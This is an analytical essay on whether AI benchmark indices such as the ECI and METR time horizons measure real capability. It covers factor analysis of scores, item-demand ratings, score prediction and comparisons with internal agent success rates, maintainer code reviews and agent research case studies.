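Epoch AI describes the 2024 accelerations in the ECI and in METR's time horizons as consistent with each other. Sceptics reply that the two measures may agree because they share a distortion. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where those models are strongest, so some of the acceleration may come from the change in tests.

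A simplified index shows how this could happen. Suppose models' factual recall improves by a constant 6 points a year and their reasoning by a constant 14. If 80% of the benchmarks test recall and the rest test reasoning, the index rises by 7.6 points a year. If designers then switch to a mix in which 80% test reasoning, it rises by 12.4. The index is now rising 63% faster, although neither ability has sped up.

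METR's tasks could produce a similar bend. The shortest are single steps in software work, while the longer ones require many steps in a row, so small differences in accuracy per step add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake 61% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that is right 98% of the time. The long tasks may therefore separate models more sharply than the short ones, but METR fits each model with a single slope across all the tasks. The best models moved from the short tasks to the long ones at about the time the trend bent.

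WeirdML, a single benchmark that didn't go through this change, shows no acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts its results into time horizons using a language model's estimates of how long the tasks would take people. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later, doubling every 5.3 months. It then rose to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.6 months. The difference between the two rates means little because the uncertainty interval for GPT-4's horizon runs from 4 to 51 minutes.

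Several separate results are the best evidence that the acceleration isn't an artifact of the analysis. Epoch AI built its mathematics index from individual questions, each with its own difficulty and slope, and the index still accelerated. Epoch's conclusion also held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On METR's tasks, Fithian's more flexible curve made the later growth look even faster relative to the earlier growth. If METR's rigid curve had created the acceleration, a better-fitting curve should have reduced it.

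These results don't rule out a tilt towards reasoning, because the harder mathematics questions reward reasoning too. Models that don't reason at length provide a better test, since new benchmarks that favour reasoning should make their progress look slower. In Epoch AI's September figures, the best score among these models rose only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then 10 points by February 2025, so the rate went from about 1 point a year to 11. Even if the original GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its interval, the earlier rate was only about 6 points a year. Some of the later models may have learnt from data produced for or by reasoning models, but a tilt in the tests alone doesn't explain why progress sped up.

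The acceleration is therefore probably real for work that software can check, although the change in tests may have exaggerated its size. Agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons adds less support than it appears to. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the two measures together provide as much evidence as 1.25 independent measures.

### How many dimensions benchmark scores have

Researchers use *factor analysis* and the closely related *principal component analysis* to find out how many separate quantities underlie a table of scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation.

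Nearly every analysis finds one dominant factor, but the share of variation it explains differs widely. Krakauer compared 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90% of the variation and the second 7%. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, put the first component's share at only about half. Krakauer cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, as do Zeng and Papailiopoulos, but one source gives the general factor's share as 66% and the other as 85%.

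A high share doesn't require anything more mysterious than a high average correlation. If every pair of *k* benchmarks correlates at *r*, the first component explains

$$\frac{1 + (k - 1)r}{k}$$

of the variation. Krakauer's four-benchmark analysis of models from March 2023 to March 2024 had an average correlation of 0.90, for which the formula gives 92.5%. The measured share was 92%. The first component therefore repeats what the correlations already showed, and it is no better at separating capability from shared error.

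One explanation, from Kearns, is that the factor mostly stood in for model size on a large public leaderboard of open models, because larger models did better at nearly everything. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, allowing for measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor and predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit better than an approach based on scaling laws.

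Epoch's second component gave high weights to agentic tasks, such as using a computer, and negative weights to vision and difficult mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognized this pattern as Claude's. The models with the highest values on the component were all from Anthropic, and those with the lowest were all from OpenAI. However, the component was only borderline significant compared with random data, and Epoch filled many gaps in the table with estimates from similar models.

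Zeng and Papailiopoulos make a stronger case for a second dimension. They collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled less than a quarter of the full table. In the largest sets of models and benchmarks with no missing scores, two factors explained over 90% of the variation. When they hid some of the scores and tried to recover them using different numbers of factors, two factors worked best. A second number for each model therefore helps predict scores, which is a better reason to include it than a significance test.

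### Why an old factor may not fit a new model

Epoch AI distinguishes two possible reasons why one factor dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Past benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

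A new model could distinguish the two explanations if its developer put all its effort into programming. The model should also improve at mathematics and biology if the deep explanation is right, but not if the contingent one is, in which case an index made up mostly of programming tests would overrate it. Epoch regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

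The ADeLe Team, which developed an alternative method, gives a more general reason for caution. Factor analysis finds only abilities in which the sampled models differ, because an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, explains none of the variation. In 2023, no leading model worked through problems at length before answering, so no analysis of those models could have found a factor for that ability. The transcript judges that underestimated the first reasoning models had the same difficulty, because they had only earlier models to learn from.

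Krakauer's results may show such a change. From September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, the first component's share fell to 64%, and a second factor seemed to separate depth of search from breadth of recall. But that period contains only four models, which can differ in at most three independent directions. The first component would therefore explain at least a third of the variation, and usually much more, even if the scores were random. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

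### Rating what each item demands

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, defines its scale from the items rather than the models. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the method is joint work with researchers at Princeton and the Universitat Politècnica de València. Its rubrics describe 18 demands, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, at levels from 0 to above 5. A question might require level 4 reasoning but only level 1 knowledge of history. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, with 289,944 ratings in total.

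The evaluator then runs a model on the items and measures how quickly its success rate falls as each demand rises. This gives a profile of 18 abilities. A prediction program trained on the same results uses an item's ratings to estimate how likely the model is to solve it, even if the model has never attempted that item.

The ADeLe Team scored the predictions by how often they gave a higher probability to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Across 15 models, the average was 0.82 for new items from familiar tasks and 0.80 for items from unfamiliar tasks. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.88 and 0.85. The small drop suggests that the ratings capture something that carries over between tasks.

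The ratings can also show whether benchmarks test what their designers intended. For each of 14 benchmarks, the team listed the demands it was claimed to measure and those it actually measured. The lists overlapped most for SciBench, a set of university science problems, where they contained five different demands and shared two. For nine benchmarks, including questions from the SAT and LSAT, the lists shared none. This comparison depends on how the team interpreted the claims about each benchmark and where it set the threshold for counting a demand as measured, so it is less secure than the predictions.

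An item's rating stays the same when new models arrive, whereas the ECI's difficulty estimates can change. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) therefore argues that progress in AI doesn't saturate the scale. But if a model solves almost every item in the collection, its profile gives only lower bounds on its abilities, however careful the ratings are. The published results cover only models from early 2025 or earlier, such as OpenAI's o1, and the team says that much stronger models have appeared since.

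ADeLe also has a shared error. If its rubrics overrate the difficulty of long, technical questions, they do so across all 16,108 items, and adding more items won't help. But this error has little to do with which models were sampled, so an evaluator can learn something by comparing ADeLe's conclusions with those of a factor analysis.

### Checks on a combined estimate

An evaluator can hide some of a model's scores, predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the hidden scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a program called BenchPress to do this, and half of its predictions were within 4.6 points of the hidden score. In a harder test, they predicted scores for 27 newly released models, using only data that predated each model and five of its own scores. The median error was only slightly higher, at 4.83 points. The factors found in older models therefore still predicted these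 newer models' scores fairly well.

Predictions with an error of that size are accurate enough for deciding whether a benchmark is worth running, but often not for ranking frontier models. BenchPress preserved 92.1% of the pairwise rankings on each benchmark with a five-point margin allowed, and the leading models are often less than five points apart. Part of the error comes from the scores themselves, which developers and outside testers produced with different harnesses and settings.

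Predictions were less reliable for models with few known scores, few similar models in the data or no recent models to compare with. A model that is far more capable than earlier ones is likely to have all three disadvantages. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) gives an extreme example from a similar test. One benchmark had only two earlier scores, and a new model scored 15 standard deviations above their average. One prediction method then had an error of 1.41 standard deviations on the remaining scores, about 40% larger than the usual error from guessing the average. A newer method's error was 0.72 standard deviations.

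Predicting hidden benchmark scores accurately can't rule out an error that all the benchmarks share. If developers had trained equally hard for all 133 benchmarks, scores on each would predict scores on the others very well, and all of them would overstate what the models could do elsewhere. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that hasn't leaked, to see whether the general factor still predicts the results. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what its developer trained it on. Published benchmarks are also a biased sample, because those on which top models do badly attract more attention.

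Leaving out a whole family of benchmarks is a better check for shared error than leaving out benchmarks at random. Suppose an index contains six programming benchmarks and two in other fields, and a new model gains 10 points on each of the six but only 2 on each of the others. The average gain is 8 points. If the evaluator drops any two benchmarks at random, the average stays between 7.3 and 10, so it looks stable, but it falls to 2 if the evaluator drops all the programming benchmarks.

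Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random when they tested the ECI's trend, so each of their 100 versions probably still included most benchmark families. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and WeirdML come closer to testing families separately, and their results on the acceleration differ. METR reportedly repeated its analysis of Anthropic's models with other benchmarks and usually got a similar result. That agreement is weaker evidence if the other benchmarks also used tasks that software can mark, and readers can't check whether they did.

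The evaluator can also look for measurements with different weaknesses. Ten benchmarks with ρ = 0.6 provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and adding a thousand more of the same kind raises this by only 0.1. Adding one equally precise measurement with an unrelated error raises the total by 1, if the evaluator weights everything by its precision. Even if the new measurement has twice the standard error, it adds 0.25. A small set of proofs or research plans marked by experts may therefore be more useful than another large programming benchmark. Experts have biases, but these are unlikely to be correlated with the errors caused by leaked answers or a faulty test program. Field data can also provide a measurement with different errors.

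Finally, the published interval should include the shared error. If the index has a standard error of SE_index from ordinary noise and the evaluator thinks the shared error has a typical size of SE_shared, the total is

$$SE_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{index}}^2 + SE_{\text{shared}}^2}$$

The ECI's 90% intervals for the strongest models are about six points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.8 points. A shared error of 3 points would raise the total standard error to 3.5 points and widen the interval to about 11.5 points. Even if the index had no other error, the interval would be almost 10 points wide.

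BenchPress publishes 90% intervals based on how far its earlier predictions missed. These intervals include any kind of error that affected those predictions, but they cover benchmark scores rather than capability, and they can be too narrow for a model unlike the earlier ones. METR assessed Anthropic's rate of progress less formally, and its staff's overall judgment allowed a wider range than its statistical interval.

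The size of the shared error is the hardest part to estimate. One approach is to calculate capability separately from each family of tests. If mathematics, programming and expert-marked work put a model at 158, 162 and 166, the average is 162 with a standard error of 2.3, however many items each family contains. This standard error accounts for errors shared within a family but not for errors common to all three, such as a harness that holds the model back on every task. The evaluator needs evidence from outside the tests to estimate those.

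## Comparing the estimates with results on real work

An estimate above a benchmark's ceiling is useful only if it predicts performance on tasks that weren't used to produce it. Results from real work can test this, because nobody used them to fit the indices. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google both published figures on how often AI agents succeed at work assigned by the companies' own staff. Other researchers have asked experts to judge models' code and research papers much as they would judge a colleague's.

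### What OpenAI measured

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its coding agents were completing on their own nearly half of the research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours. The tasks are real assignments from the company's researchers.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An earlier OpenAI report, from September, explains how the company produced its first figures of this kind. An AI classifier decided whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method for November, so some of these details may have changed.

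Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the measured success rate, because tasks with unclear outcomes tend to be harder for agents. Suppose the outcome is clear for 60% of tasks, and agents succeed at 46% of those but only 20% of the rest. Their true success rate is then about 36%.

Counting only unaided successes has the opposite effect. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so an agent that rarely finishes such a task alone may finish it fairly often with a little help. A researcher may also step in because they have changed their mind about what they want, which isn't evidence about the agent's ability.

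Success varies greatly with the type of work. Three of the rates in the table come from OpenAI's summary, and the other two, for technical questions and for building environments, come from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
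| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

With differences this large, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks and writing code to run models the other 80%, the average is 36%. If monitoring grows to half of the tasks, the average is 52%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

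The September report gives some reason to take this warning seriously. In January, researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they were using agents much more for technical help and monitoring, the two types of work with the highest success rates in November. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the average. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

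### Naam's conversion

Naam compares these results with 80%-success time horizons inferred from the ECI and concludes that the benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do.

Naam starts with the rule that a gain of about five ECI points goes with a doubling of the horizon. He puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, so by this rule a model five points above it would have a horizon of eight hours. He then finds the task length at which agents inside each company succeed 80% of the time, which is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Finally, he divides the inferred horizon by the internal one, which gives a ratio of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

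Multiplying back gives inferred horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI's models and 6.2 hours for Google's. Both are longer than the four hours for Mythos Preview, so the rule has to hold beyond that model. But this is a fairly small source of error. If a model's ECI is three points too high, its inferred horizon is about 1.5 times too long, which explains very little of a 33-fold gap.

Google's figure comes from its release of Gemini 4 Argon. Google published a chart much like OpenAI's, but for only one period, so it can't show whether agents are improving. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. He doesn't mention doing the same for Google, so the two ratios may not be comparable.

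### Whether the two horizons are comparable

An hour of human work means different things in the two measurements. Naam cites an estimate that specialists such as OpenAI's researchers may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If specialists are ten times as fast, the remaining gap is a factor of 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google. If they are three times as fast, the gaps are factors of 11 and 14.

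OpenAI's hours are also estimates and could be too low, as METR's first estimates for the NanoGPT speedrun were. If the real times are twice OpenAI's estimates, its internal horizon should be twice as long and the ratio half as large.

The choice of 80% success matters even more, because some real assignments are impossible for any agent. An assignment may depend on a broken tool, or the researcher may not have said what they wanted. The table uses the simple curve *h*/(*h* + *t*) to show the effect on an agent that would have a 50% horizon of eight hours if every assignment were possible.

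| Impossible assignments | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 5% | 7.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | none |

If 15% of assignments are impossible, the 80% horizon is 75% shorter than it would otherwise be, while the 50% horizon is only 30% shorter. Naam is right to adjust for such assignments, and he says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But changing the assumed share of impossible assignments by a few percentage points can halve or double an 80% horizon, so a ratio of 33 is much less precise than it looks.

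The gap is smaller at 50% success. With METR's curve and β = 1, an 80% horizon of 8.8 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 35 hours. Fitting the same type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for October gives an estimated internal 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. For this fit, we treat two to four hours as 2.8 hours and four to eight hours as 5.7, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of the two 50% horizons is about 16, and dividing by ten to adjust for expertise would reduce it to 1.6.

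This shows that different units and different success rates could account for most of Naam's gap, but not that the benchmark horizons are right, since the factor of ten is the top of a range. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several reasons, which METR acknowledges, why some of the gap may be real. Software scores all of METR's tasks, and none of them involve working with or against other agents. Few tasks require the model to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize mistakes. Real work often does, so a real task can be harder for a model than a benchmark task that takes a person just as long.

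Agents' success on OpenAI's own tasks rose in the same months as their scores on METR's benchmark, although the horizons in hours differ. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers on a large scale.

### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that real performance is improving much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap therefore grows every month. Fitting the curve to OpenAI's published rates for March as well as October gives mixed evidence for this.

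| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At that rate it would rise 9.6 points in seven months, and by the five-point rule the horizon should have grown by a factor of 3.8. The horizon at 50% success grew by a factor of 2.6, or one doubling every five months, which is slower than the index implies but not dramatically so. At 80% success it hardly grew, which supports Naam.

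The two results differ because the odds of success rose more on the four-to-eight-hour tasks than on the two-to-four-hour ones. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, so tasks have to be shortened more to raise the success rate from 46% to 80%. The 80% horizons in the table are also extrapolated a long way, since neither group of tasks had a success rate near 80%. The published percentages are rounded, and that alone could put the March figure anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October figure anywhere from 13 to 21. Naam's 16 minutes matches the table partly by coincidence, because he adjusted the success rates and the table uses unadjusted ones.

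A flattening curve could mean that agents are getting better at long tasks while broken tools and unclear instructions keep causing failures on short ones. It could also mean that agents still make careless mistakes on short tasks. Either way, reliability matters to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but only careless mistakes would be a limit on the model itself.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

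OpenAI's data measure how often agents succeed, but not how a benchmark would have scored the same work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of open-source software, who decide which changes to accept, reviewed AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified items. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

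METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 solutions that five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, wrote for 95 items. METR didn't tell them which changes came from a model. For each change, they either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave a main reason.

Maintainers can disagree even about good work, so METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which gives a model with 34% of its solutions accepted an adjusted score of 50%.

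After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the difference was 35 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that the reviewers' inconsistency affects human and AI work in the same proportion. Some reviewers may have recognized the human solutions, which would make the 68% figure too high and the adjusted gap too wide. METR also tried a more lenient rule, under which a solution passed if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human solutions met this standard, but the models' scores were still only around half their test scores.

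Maintainers rejected solutions for different reasons. Some solutions didn't fix the reported problem, and others broke something elsewhere in the project. These solutions passed the tests despite being wrong by the benchmark's own standard, so the score overstates how many problems the model solved. Other solutions worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The score correctly counts these as working, but the maintainers also judged how the code was written.

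OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct solutions. METR checked 31 failed solutions to 27 items for this fault, and maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution on only one item. METR's sample was small, and OpenAI had picked items that its model kept failing, so the two results don't conflict. A benchmark can have tests that are too strict on some items and too lenient on others, and correcting only one of these faults could make its scores less accurate.

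METR's study measures how useful the models' first drafts were, which is a lower bound on what they could do with feedback. The models had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have solved many of the style problems. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

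The evidence about trends is weaker. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap for current models is unknown.

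### Research without a marking scheme

An agent changing software starts with a reported problem, but an agent doing research also has to decide what would count as an answer. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (July 2026) describes two case studies that tested whether agents can do this. The researchers asked the people who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down the papers' main research questions. They then gave agents the questions and thousands of dollars of credit for using AI models. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the results.

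The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the original human authors had taken. But when those authors reviewed the finished papers, they rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 4 for quality and the other 1 out of 4. The agents' main weakness was that they couldn't tell when they had answered a question adequately. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had similar results.

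Two failures are too few to give a good estimate of how often agents would fail. Even if agents succeeded 78% of the time, they would fail twice in a row about one time in 20. Original authors may also be hard on work that competes with their own. However, the agents had proposed similar directions, so the rejections are less likely to be due to a preference for another approach. The studies are more useful for showing which part of the work went wrong. An agent can run every experiment correctly and still stop too early, and a benchmark with an automatic marker wouldn't detect this because the marker determines when the task is finished.

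Some OpenAI researchers see a similar weakness. Infobae reports that they think agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people must check closely before using it on a larger scale. The researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but those who worked on the first stage of training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they developed some ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. The models' failure at METR's evaluation-design task also suggests that they lack research taste.

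### When a failure rate understates usefulness

An agent can be valuable even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the researcher does the work from scratch after a failure. If it takes 20 minutes to check the agent's work, the researcher spends just under two hours per task on average and saves more than an hour. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average rises to about three hours and seven minutes, so using the agent wastes time even though its success rate is the same.

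OpenAI's staff think that agents save time. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the agents. Both questions were hypothetical, and the respondents help build the product, so their answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of hours saved.

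Controlled trials should give a firmer answer, but they have become harder to run. METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer data suggest a real speed-up, but that the trial is no longer reliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it. This removes the tasks with the largest expected gains, so the trial probably understates the speed-up. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how much work they finish.

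### Separating errors from real differences

A discrepancy between a benchmark and real work is due to measurement error if correcting the units, the items or the marking would remove it. For example, some tests passed faulty code, and an hour means different things to METR's testers and OpenAI's staff. The internal data on real work can also be inaccurate, because impossible assignments make it understate what agents can do.

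If a discrepancy remains after such corrections, the benchmark measures something different from what the job requires. Code can work and still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept, and an experiment can be sound without answering the research question. In these cases the benchmark score may be an accurate estimate of capability on well-specified tasks, but evaluators need separate evidence to estimate useful work, because no correction to the score can provide it.

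Naam's ratios combine both kinds of discrepancy, so they don't show how much of the gap is error. OpenAI could measure this by taking a random sample of its internal tasks, repairing the broken ones, and paying skilled outsiders to do the whole sample under METR's timing rules. If agents then reached 80% success on tasks that took these people several hours, the gap would come mostly from differences in how task length is measured and from broken tasks. If agents still reached 80% only on tasks of around 16 minutes, the benchmark tasks would be much easier for models than real tasks of the same length.
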